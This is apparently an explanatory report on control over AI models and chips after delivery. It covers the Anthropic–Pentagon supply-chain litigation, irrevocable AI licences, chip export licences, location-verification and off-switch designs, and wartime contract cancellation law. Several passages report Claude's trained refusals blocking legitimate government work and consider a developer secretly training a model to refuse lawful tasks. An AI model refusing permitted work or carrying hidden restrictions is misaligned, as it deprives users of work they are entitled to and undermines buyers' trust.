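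Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The central issue was the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word refers to hostile conduct because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read it to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

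The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might not perform as needed. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped government users more than once. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure where the contractual limits lay. The government had by then abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found Anthropic's control over training and possible updates sufficient.

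The past refusals are weak evidence that Anthropic would deliberately disable a military version of Claude. In the case that government lawyers cited repeatedly before Judge Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. Some of its requests failed, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that a trained refusal can block legitimate work by accident.

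The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. It also rejected the claim that the process was unfair, because the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and let it contest the exclusion afterwards. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, the majority said that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

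Katsas and Rao had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two decisions are compatible as readings of differently worded laws, but the courts' conclusions about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute, yet one court thought he was punishing speech and the other thought he was rejecting a supplier's terms.

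### Open restrictions and hidden sabotage

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and that the Pentagon had failed to support its finding of any supply chain risk. She described the designation as a "spectacular overreach" (Law & Crime, *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*).

The strongest support for her position is that Anthropic enforced its restrictions openly. A saboteur needs the buyer to believe the product will work, whereas a supplier that announces two forbidden uses lets the buyer plan around them, for instance by using another system to select targets or by refusing to sign. The Pentagon already knew about both limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

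The government answered that a supplier willing to impose its moral views openly might also build them into its models secretly. Its lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This is a real difficulty, but it applies to every developer, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If anything, Anthropic's willingness to lose a contract over openly stated limits is evidence that it was not planning to impose them secretly.

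The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also cover almost any AI company, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic made this argument on 13 October when it asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It wrote that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise contrasts the majority's use of a dictionary with what Congress said about the threats it meant to address. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures could still narrow the law, but only if courts examine whether an agency actually considered them.

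Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the government urged the full court to deny a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the circuit has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

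The surviving designation binds defence contractors until a court or the Pentagon changes it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to check their government work for indirect as well as direct uses of Claude. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude, or contractors from using it for private customers. Lin's ruling for Anthropic therefore protects most of the company's business but does not restore its military sales.

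### A licence the supplier could not revoke

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, pursued a related aim. In March 2026 it proposed a procurement clause requiring an "irrevocable" licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. It produced another draft in June.

The March wording would have bound the supplier without requiring the government to keep buying. It resembles the finance leases discussed earlier, in which "irrevocable" protects only one side. A developer that accepted it could not lawfully withdraw permission because it disapproved of a lawful use, even if its usual policy prohibited that use.

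The practical effect of an irrevocable licence depends on where the model runs. Anthropic already could not switch off Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so the licence would mainly have removed its legal grounds for complaint. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could still cut off access, but doing so would be unlawful.

A licence permits the use of a model but does not guarantee that the model will do what the user asks. An agency worried about refusals would need a separate promise about the model's behaviour. A developer might be unable to keep that promise, because training does not give it exact control. The licence by itself also would not oblige the developer to train a successor, or settle the Pentagon's fear that the successor might contain hidden restrictions.

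Permanent permission also creates a safety risk. If a developer discovered after delivery that a model gave dangerously wrong answers in some situations, it could warn the government but could not withdraw the licence. An exception for serious defects would address this, but the two sides would need to agree on who decides whether a defect is serious. Otherwise the developer could use the exception to bring back the restrictions it had given up.

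### Why an unused power to refuse can look like a defect

A small chance of refusal is an inconvenience for most customers, but for a military buyer it can outweigh everything else. Suppose Claude is worth 10 units more to the Pentagon than the next best model, but a refusal during an operation would do 2,000 units of harm. The Pentagon would prefer the weaker model if it thought the chance of such a refusal was above one in 200, so Anthropic could lose the sale without ever refusing anything.

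Testing can reduce this uncertainty. If the Pentagon ran about 600 realistic and independent trials without a refusal, it could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a refusal was below one in 200. It would have to repeat the trials for each new model, and it might still miss a restriction that takes effect only in rare conditions. An ordinary customer can accept the remaining doubt more easily than a commander whose troops depend on the model.

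Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, takes the buyer's side and criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Officials may hesitate because they are unsure whether a planned use is banned, and a contractor may refuse to help for fear of breaching its own agreement with the developer. Both can happen even if the developer has no view on the operation and cannot stop it. This explains how the Pentagon could regard Anthropic's limits as a veto even though Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce them.

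The same reasoning supports choosing another supplier, but it does not justify most of what Hegseth ordered in February. A company that sells unrelated software to the military gains no power over military operations by using Claude in its accounts department. Keeping Claude for a six-month transition during a conflict is also hard to reconcile with treating Anthropic as likely to sabotage its next model, although the government may have needed that time to replace Claude.

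Anthropic could have offered more certainty without giving up its two bans. The contract could have let the Pentagon keep a tested version of the model for a fixed period, required notice of any known change in what the model refuses to do, and defined which tasks count as surveillance or autonomous warfare. These terms would have addressed accidental refusals and sudden changes. However, Hegseth's public statements suggest that he objected in principle to any private limit on a lawful military decision, and the terms would not have resolved that objection.

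The dispute makes it riskier for other developers to state restrictions openly. A developer that writes a limit into its contract now risks losing the government as a customer and, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, being excluded from other companies' defence work too. It can avoid such a dispute by dropping the limit, or by signing a contract without it, raising no objection, and training the model to refuse anyway. The second option would create the kind of hidden restriction the Pentagon said it feared.

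## Export licences and control over chips after delivery

The American government was Anthropic's customer in the Pentagon dispute, but it also has power over contracts it is not a party to, because companies often need an export licence to send advanced chips abroad. If the government refuses or withdraws the licence, the supplier cannot lawfully deliver, even under a contract that neither side may cancel. A law passed after the contract is signed can also block delivery, as happened with American fuel for India's Tarapur reactors.

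If a government order blocks delivery, the buyer may get neither chips nor compensation. The Uniform Commercial Code excuses a seller that fails to deliver because it is obeying such an order in good faith, unless the seller took on that risk in the contract. A buyer that wants protection has to negotiate for it in advance, for example by requiring the seller to return the buyer's deposit.

American export licences are more revocable than any of the contracts described so far. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, every licence is subject to "revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice", whereas SpaceX must give Anthropic 90 days' notice. The bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, can also stop a shipment already on its way and order its return. The exporter need not have done anything wrong, because the Bureau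 of Industry and Security (2011) explained in a rule change that it could revoke a licence if the United States had since acquired an interest in preventing the export, including a foreign policy interest.

### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment to make memory chips in China. They used to receive this equipment under the Validated End-User programme, which lets approved plants import listed goods without a separate licence for each supplier. In 2023 the Biden administration widened the programme to cover most of the American goods, software and technology these plants needed.

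The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew this standing permission from Samsung, SK Hynix and a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. The bureau published the rule on 2 September 2025 without first asking for comments, and it took effect on 31 December. The bureau expected 1,000 more licence applications a year, which it estimated would take 495 hours in total, or about half an hour each. That estimate excludes a plant's losses while it waits for a machine.

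The companies had 120 days to obtain licences. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the bureau intended to license equipment for running the existing plants, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports that the bureau then granted both companies annual licences for 2026. The companies now need a renewal each year to keep a permission that previously continued unless the government withdrew it.

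The equipment already installed in China kept working, and the government could withhold only new machines. This may explain why Samsung and SK Hynix increased their spending on equipment in China, which *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports. In the investment example above, the risk of revocation discouraged the buyer from investing because revocation made its whole investment worthless. If a buyer can keep using what has already arrived, the same risk gives it a reason to buy early.

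Installed machines still need maintenance, which gives a government some power over them. The Match Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would require companies to get American permission before servicing restricted chipmaking tools in China. An earlier draft would have banned it outright.

By November 2026 the American government was withholding approval for tools that SK Hynix needed in Dalian. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reports that the delay threatened the company's planned investment in New York, which faced a year-end tax deadline. The investment would pay for two memory-chip plants in Marcy, according to *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (TechSpot, 2026). Each side had something the other wanted, as in a commercial hold-up, but only the government could change the rules.

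### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be weak enough to sell to China without an export licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed one. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion loss on stock it could no longer sell and on purchases it had committed to make from suppliers. In July Nvidia said that the government had assured it of licences, and in August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China.

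In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200, this time for a 25 per cent share. A January 2026 rule set the other conditions. The bureau would decide applications case by case, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. The total computing power of the chips sent to China could not exceed half that of the chips American customers received. The exporter also had to certify that the sales would not cause a shortage in the United States, and the buyer needed procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users.

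The government can check most of these conditions before a chip leaves the country. However, the buyer could break the condition on remote users a year after delivery. The government could then refuse further licences, but the rule gave it no way to switch off the chips the buyer already had.

A licence also does not guarantee delivery. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes official records of licences granted to Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, with entries labelled "Approved, not shipped." Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. The government could still withdraw permission for chips that had not shipped, but it could no longer control those that Chinese customers had received.

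### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

In November 2025 the Department of Commerce authorised exports of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 had to meet security and reporting requirements. Microsoft had separate licences to send chips to data centres in the Emirates.

The government can withhold chips that G42 has not yet received, so its threat to do so weakens as deliveries proceed. Suppose the 35,000 chips arrived in five equal shipments. After the first shipment, G42 would have 28,000 chips to lose by breaking a condition, but after the fourth it would have 7,000. After the last, the threat would depend on G42 wanting more chips later or needing repairs and software. Each shipment lowers L in the deterrence inequality and raises the number of chips that G42 could misuse.

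A licence for Microsoft leaves more control over the chips in American hands. Microsoft is subject to American courts wherever its servers are, and it can close a customer's account. The Emirati government could still seize the buildings, but it would have to do so openly.

### Finding out where the chips went

The government can act on a breach only if it knows about it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare methods that the bureau could introduce within about a year. They favour methods that exporters or independent auditors can carry out, because the bureau has a small budget and outdated technology. The table gives their ratings of four ways to check where chips are.

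| Check | Rated effectiveness | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the data centre | High | The listed chips are in the building | Expensive, and the owner can stage it |
| Live video inspection | Medium | The same, at lower cost | The owner can fake the video with AI |
| Random return request | High | A selected chip was nearby when requested | The owner can send a copy with a false serial number |
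| Measuring response delay | High | A working chip is within some distance of a trusted server | Cannot detect chips in transit or storage |

Inspection visits can fail to detect smuggling when the smugglers prepare for them. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they replaced the missing machines with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people they meet and test whether the equipment works.

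A random return request would let the bureau check chips without travelling to them. The bureau would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A smuggler would struggle to bring the right chip back from another country in time. If an owner had diverted 10 per cent of a large fleet, a request for 30 random chips would include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One American centre with 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

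### How a chip can prove its location

Measuring delay is even cheaper and can be done repeatedly. It relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each advanced chip. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and records how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an earlier reply.

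The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies in 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply to a server in Singapore in under 26 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen. A slow reply is less informative because the chip might be nearby on a poor connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

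A smuggler could cheat a location check in several ways. Routing traffic indirectly obscures the chip's location. A private high-speed line lets a distant chip respond sooner than it could over the public internet, though still no faster than light. A strict time limit would catch this but would also reject some correctly located chips on slow networks. An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many servers near countries with a high risk of smuggling and registering each chip to a particular site.

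They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The method's main limitation is that a chip cannot respond to the servers while it is packed in a crate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, when a shell company in a country such as Malaysia relabels the chips and sends them on. A register would also help with this, because the bureau could investigate chips that had left the factory but never responded from their registered site.

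Nvidia has begun to use a form of location check through its Fleet Intelligence software, which sends data from a customer's servers to a service Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software then covered just over 100,000 chips, less than half the number Anthropic rents in Colossus 1 alone.

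It is unclear what happens to a neocloud that refuses to comply or reports a missing chip. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. Before the announcement, Nvidia had reportedly made the software a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partners get preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia can therefore threaten to withhold future supply, but it would lose sales if it carried out the threat.

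### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required exported AI chips to include location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the Super Micro charges of the previous week had made the bill more urgent.

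The committee's version was milder than the original. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch, and that it let existing security practices count towards compliance. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diverted chips.

In early December congressional leaders agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill, which both houses still had to pass and the president had to sign. Eastland reports that the Act would direct the Department of Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. These measures would make breaches easier to detect, but they would not give the government a way to disable a chip it found in the wrong place.

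### A chip that stops without a new licence

A renewable chip licence would provide control over chips after delivery. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed that chips should work only while they held an up-to-date operating licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) described a basic version that manufacturers could deliver to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the software built into the hardware. In this version, an expert with physical access to a chip might defeat the one component that enforced the licence.

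In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) instead proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each new chip. Each circuit controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data, and has a counter that starts at zero when the power comes on. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that approves the chip's use. The authority signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence. The circuit checks the signature and raises its counter. Every operation lowers the counter by one, and when it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work.

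A smuggled chip in a shielded room with no internet connection would still run out of permitted operations and stop, so no one would have to find it or send it an "off" signal. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts of the chip that those circuits control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100. The design is for future chips and would not affect the millions already sold.

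A shorter licence would stop a dangerous training run sooner but would make an ordinary network failure more disruptive. Petrie recommends allowing several days of use so that chips can keep running if their connection fails. If a licence allowed seven days of full use, a chip could keep running for up to seven days after a regulator decided to stop it, or longer if its owner used it lightly, because the counter measures work done rather than time elapsed.

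*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents such licences as a "pause button" for AI development. Chips would stop working unless someone renewed their licences, so a pause would require no action. Revocation would be automatic in that sense, but people would still decide whether to renew. Although the technology would make a cutoff effective, a government that wanted its AI industry to keep growing might approve every request, including those from developers that had broken a safety condition.

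### Back doors and off switches

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors" in the H20, hidden ways for an outsider to track or control the chip. The regulator cited calls by American politicians for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The next month its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in off switch would be a permanent flaw that attackers would eventually learn to use. He said the function that erases a lost phone is different because the phone's owner chooses to turn it on.

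The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* extends the objection to location checks, but these carry different risks from an off switch. If an attacker defeated a location check, the bureau would receive a false report, or the attacker might learn where the chips were. An attacker who captured an off switch could disable the chips in every hospital and power company that depended on them at the same time. Fleet Intelligence fits Reber's distinction fairly well because the customer installs it and it only reads data, though it is less voluntary now that foreign neoclouds must use it.

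Petrie answers some of the security objections. His main design stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker who took one apart would find only a public key, which can check licences but not create them. Anyone who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences, so he recommends splitting control of it among several independent parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips. These measures reduce the risks, but no chipmaker has tested them on a large fleet in commercial use.

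They also do little for a buyer who fears the authority itself. A Chinese company would worry that the American government might refuse to renew its licences during a trade dispute, and a perfectly secure mechanism would make that refusal more effective. Splitting the key could help if the buyer's government held a share, but the effect would depend heavily on the rules for combining the shares. If both governments had to approve each licence, either could stop the chips, but if one approval were enough, the buyer's government could keep them running even if the United States objected.

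Supporters reply that buyers may otherwise get no chips at all. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let the bureau approve more exports, because it could catch smuggling without restricting whole countries. This argument is persuasive for a buyer in Malaysia that isn't smuggling chips and would otherwise wait for a licence. It is weaker when the chip has an off switch, since a buyer that fears a cutoff may prefer a slower Chinese chip that nobody abroad can disable.

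### Renting chips abroad instead of buying them

A Chinese company can also use American chips by renting them in another country. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. But on 19 November 2026 it introduced a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or about 20 other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

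The rule also covers chips already delivered. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre later starts renting such capacity to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner needs permission for the new use. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, until about 17 February 2027. A data centre in Malaysia might therefore have to stop serving a Chinese customer in the first year of a binding five-year contract.

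It is uncertain whether the bureau has this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A foreign data centre might also ignore the rule. The government's main threat would be to deny it future chips, which matters little to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

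A cutoff works better against a tenant than against an owner because the data centre can close the tenant's account. However, compliance is harder to check because the tenant may hide behind intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must ask whether a data centre serves restricted customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

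The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought about $4.6 billion of hardware, illustrates the difference between locating a chip and knowing who uses it. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed for more than a year on suspicion of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had studied the company's sites and "counted every one" of the chips. Even an accurate count could not show whether Chinese customers were using the chips remotely. In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract and gave Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. Megaspeed lost a place to run its chips, but it could move any it owned to another building.

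## Wartime contracts: cancellation by the buyer and stoppage by the supplier

When the American government refuses an export licence for chips, it interferes in a contract between two other parties, but in wartime it was often a party itself. It bought munitions from private companies and wanted to cancel the orders it no longer needed when the fighting ended. During the Second World War it also supplied its allies under the Lend-Lease programme, and it could stop those supplies. Britain acted more drastically in 1914, when it took two battleships that the Ottoman Empire had ordered from private British shipyards.

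### How the government got a right to cancel

During the Civil War, the American government could stop buying whenever it liked, but it owed damages like anyone else if it had promised to buy. In April 1863 it agreed to buy up to 6,000 carbines at $20 each from the Amoskeag Manufacturing Company. It later refused to accept guns under the contract, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Manufacturing Company v. United States* (1873) that it must pay for the company's losses. An army rule of 1863 avoided this liability for food supplies. The rule let the Commissary-General, the officer in charge of provisions, decide when a contract should end, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in *Krygoski Construction Company, Inc. v. The United States* (1996).

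Lawyers usually trace the general right to cancel to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Company* (1876). Corliss was making machinery for warships under Civil War contracts when the Navy suspended the work in 1869. To settle, the company offered either to keep the unfinished machinery and receive $150,000, or to deliver it as it stood for $259,068. The Navy chose delivery but had too little money to pay in full, so it gave Corliss a certificate for the rest. Congress then held up the payment pending an investigation into whether the amount could be reduced, and government lawyers argued that the Navy had no power to settle.

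The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Corliss, which had sued to enforce its settlement with the government. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that an official who can make contracts for warships must also be able to suspend them when the public interest requires it, and to agree on a price for the work already done. The case is famous for this power to cancel, but the Court also held that the settlement bound the government as firmly as the company, because both sides had known all the facts and nobody had committed fraud.

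In 1917 Congress authorized the President to modify, suspend, cancel or requisition contracts for ships and war material until six months after the final peace treaty, as long as he paid "just compensation". (The modern power to compel supply, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, comes from a later law.) Individual contracts had similar clauses. *Torncello v. United States*, a 1982 U.S. Court of Claims decision that traces this history, quotes one from a contract for Very pistols, which fire signal flares. The Army's Chief of Ordnance could cancel the undelivered pistols if he thought the end of the war, or a change in methods of warfare, had made them unnecessary. The clause limited the grounds for cancelling but let the buyer judge whether they applied.

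By the Second World War, the standard clause no longer stated grounds for termination. The government could terminate a supply contract "at any time", in whole or in part, by giving written notice. But the government used this wording only for the war period, so in practice the emergency still limited the right.

### The Contract Settlement Act of 1944

The wider right mattered because the government was buying on a far larger scale. American industry was left with $3.6 billion of undelivered war contracts at the end of the First World War. During the Second World War, TIME reported that the figure might reach $75 billion, and that many businessmen feared the unpaid claims would tie up the capital they needed to return to civilian production. Congress responded with the Contract Settlement Act, which became law on 1 July 1944, more than a year before Japan surrendered.

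Under the Act, government agencies had to settle with each supplier by agreement if they could, and otherwise pay by a formula set out in the U.S. Code's *Termination of War Contracts* (2009). The formula covered the costs the supplier had reasonably incurred for the cancelled part of the contract, the cost of settling with its own subcontractors, and the expense of storing materials and preparing its claim. The supplier also received a reasonable profit on "the preparations made and work done", but no profit on work it had not done and nothing for converting its factory to other uses.

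Suppose a company agreed to make shells for $10 million, expecting to spend $8 million and earn a $2 million profit. The government cancelled after the company had spent $2 million and done a quarter of the work. Under the ordinary rule for breach of contract, the company could claim the $2 million it had spent and the full $2 million profit. Under the formula, it would recover the same $2 million in spending but perhaps only $500,000 of profit, for the quarter of the work it had completed.

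Congress also tried to make payment fast. A supplier waiting for a settlement was to get interim finance within 30 days of a proper application. If the agency provided this as a partial payment, it was normally to pay the full contract price for finished goods and 90 per cent of the cost of materials, labour and factory overhead on the rest. Unpaid claims earned interest of 2.5 per cent a year, starting 30 days after the termination. A review board had to approve any settlement above $50,000, but if it did nothing for 30 days, the settlement counted as approved. To discourage inflated claims, the Act charged suppliers 6 per cent of any amount they overstated when applying for interim finance.

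Jones (1979), in *Termination for Convenience Costs*, counts about 319,000 settlements between July 1944 and March 1947. Many came before the war ended. Robert Hinckley, who ran the new Office of Contract Settlement, told Congress in his first report that the government had already cancelled $21 billion of contracts and had another $65 billion outstanding. He expected to cancel a further $20 billion when Germany was defeated. After Japan's surrender, his office had 177,000 prime contracts (those made directly with the government) to clear. TIME's *Government Box Score* reports that it had settled all but 23,900 by the end of the following March. The magazine gives an original value of $24.3 billion, apparently for the contracts still open.

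The Army took an average of three and a half months to pay a claim, according to an earlier TIME report that counted about 13,000 payments on 19,000 cancelled contracts. The Corliss company had still been fighting for its money seven years after the Navy stopped its work.

### Why firms still built plants

A munitions maker had to invest to fulfil a contract that its only customer could cancel at any time. It might buy an $11,000 machine that could make only one size of shot. Because the government would repay such costs if it cancelled, the firm could invest even when cancellation was likely. The repayment worked like the pledges Williamson described, except that Congress set it by statute for every war contractor.

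Suppliers knew the rules before most of the cancellations came. The Act also covered contracts that companies had already signed, because agencies had to amend any war contract that did not provide fair compensation. The government also gave suppliers money in advance. It could pay before delivery, lend, or guarantee a bank's loan. When it cancelled a contract, it could let the supplier use earlier advances to cover the cost of settling.

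Often the supplier did not have to pay for the plant. The government built about $16 billion of new facilities during the war, many of them through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that owned factories and leased them to manufacturers. If the orders stopped, the government was left with the specialised building, and the company could leave or offer to buy it. A compute supplier worried about cancellation could likewise have the customer buy the chips or pay for the building. A customer that owned the chips and could move them elsewhere would also have less to fear from hold-up by the supplier.

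None of this compensated a firm for peacetime business it had turned down. That mattered less during the war because the government had also halted production of many civilian goods, including private cars from early 1942. A compute supplier in a shortage has plenty of other customers, so it would probably want more than its costs and a modest profit in return for letting a customer cancel.

Later contractors were in a weaker position than those covered by the 1944 law. Jones, an Air Force lawyer writing about the rules of the 1970s, observes that the government holds the money until it reaches a settlement and usually has no reason to hurry. A small company that has lost its main contract may need cash badly enough to accept a low offer or leave items out of its claim. A right to compensation therefore protects a supplier much less if the buyer can take years to pay.

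### Limits on the right in peacetime

Termination for convenience was justified as a wartime emergency measure, but the military began using it in peacetime contracts in 1950, and by 1967 regulations required it in most federal procurement. In fiscal year 1970, the military terminated 7,366 prime contracts in whole or in part, according to GAO, the congressional audit office, though that count also includes terminations for default.

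The government could have the right to cancel even if the contract did not mention it. In 1958 the Army deactivated Fort Polk, Louisiana, and cancelled a $32.9 million contract to build 2,000 homes there. The builders had finished about 2 per cent of the work and wanted the profit they would have made on the rest. Their contract had no standard termination clause. In G.L. Christian and Associates, the U.S. Court of Claims (1963) read one into the contract because military procurement regulations required the clause and had the force of law. The court called the refusal to pay unearned profits "a deeply ingrained strand of public procurement policy".

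The clause gave the builders their costs plus a small profit of 8 per cent on most costs and 2 per cent on materials they had not yet used, capped at 6 per cent of total costs. On $1 million of completed work, the cap would reduce the profit from $80,000 to $60,000. The builders had also paid the original bidder $250,000 to take over the job, but the court counted only $78,483 of this as a cost because the rest was the bidder's profit. The builders therefore lost most of the $250,000 as well as the profit they had hoped to earn.

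*Torncello* concerned whether the buyer could use the clause simply to get a lower price. Soledad Enterprises had a contract to maintain the grounds of six Navy housing projects near San Diego, including all pest control at $500 a call. The Navy needed only gopher control, which normally cost far less. Soledad offered to do it for $35, but the Navy gave the work to a rival whose lower bid it had seen before signing with Soledad. Soledad later went bankrupt. When its former president, Torncello, claimed for the lost work, a contract appeals board treated the Navy as if it had terminated that part of the contract for convenience, which meant the Navy owed Soledad nothing because Soledad had done no pest control.

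The U.S. Court of Claims reversed the decision. If the Navy could promise Soledad all its pest control and then give it none without paying, its promise was illusory. Laclede's promise avoided this problem because Laclede could cancel only on an anniversary and with notice. The government argued that it had to act in good faith and could not abuse its discretion. Judge Marion Bennett thought these limits too weak, because courts presumed that officials acted in good faith unless a contractor could prove that they intended to harm it. He held that the government could use the clause only if circumstances or the parties' expectations had changed since they made the bargain. The Navy had known about the cheaper bid from the start, so this condition was not met.

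Fourteen years later another court largely removed that limit. Krygoski Construction had won a $414,696 contract to demolish an abandoned air base in Michigan, and then found asbestos in the floor tiles. The Army Corps of Engineers estimated that removing it would add about $320,000, decided that this was too big a change to make without new bids, and cancelled the contract. Krygoski bid $1.2 million the second time and lost to a company that was eventually paid $542,862. Only about a quarter of the tile in the Corps's estimate turned out to need removing, and a trial court awarded Krygoski almost $1.5 million, including lost profits.

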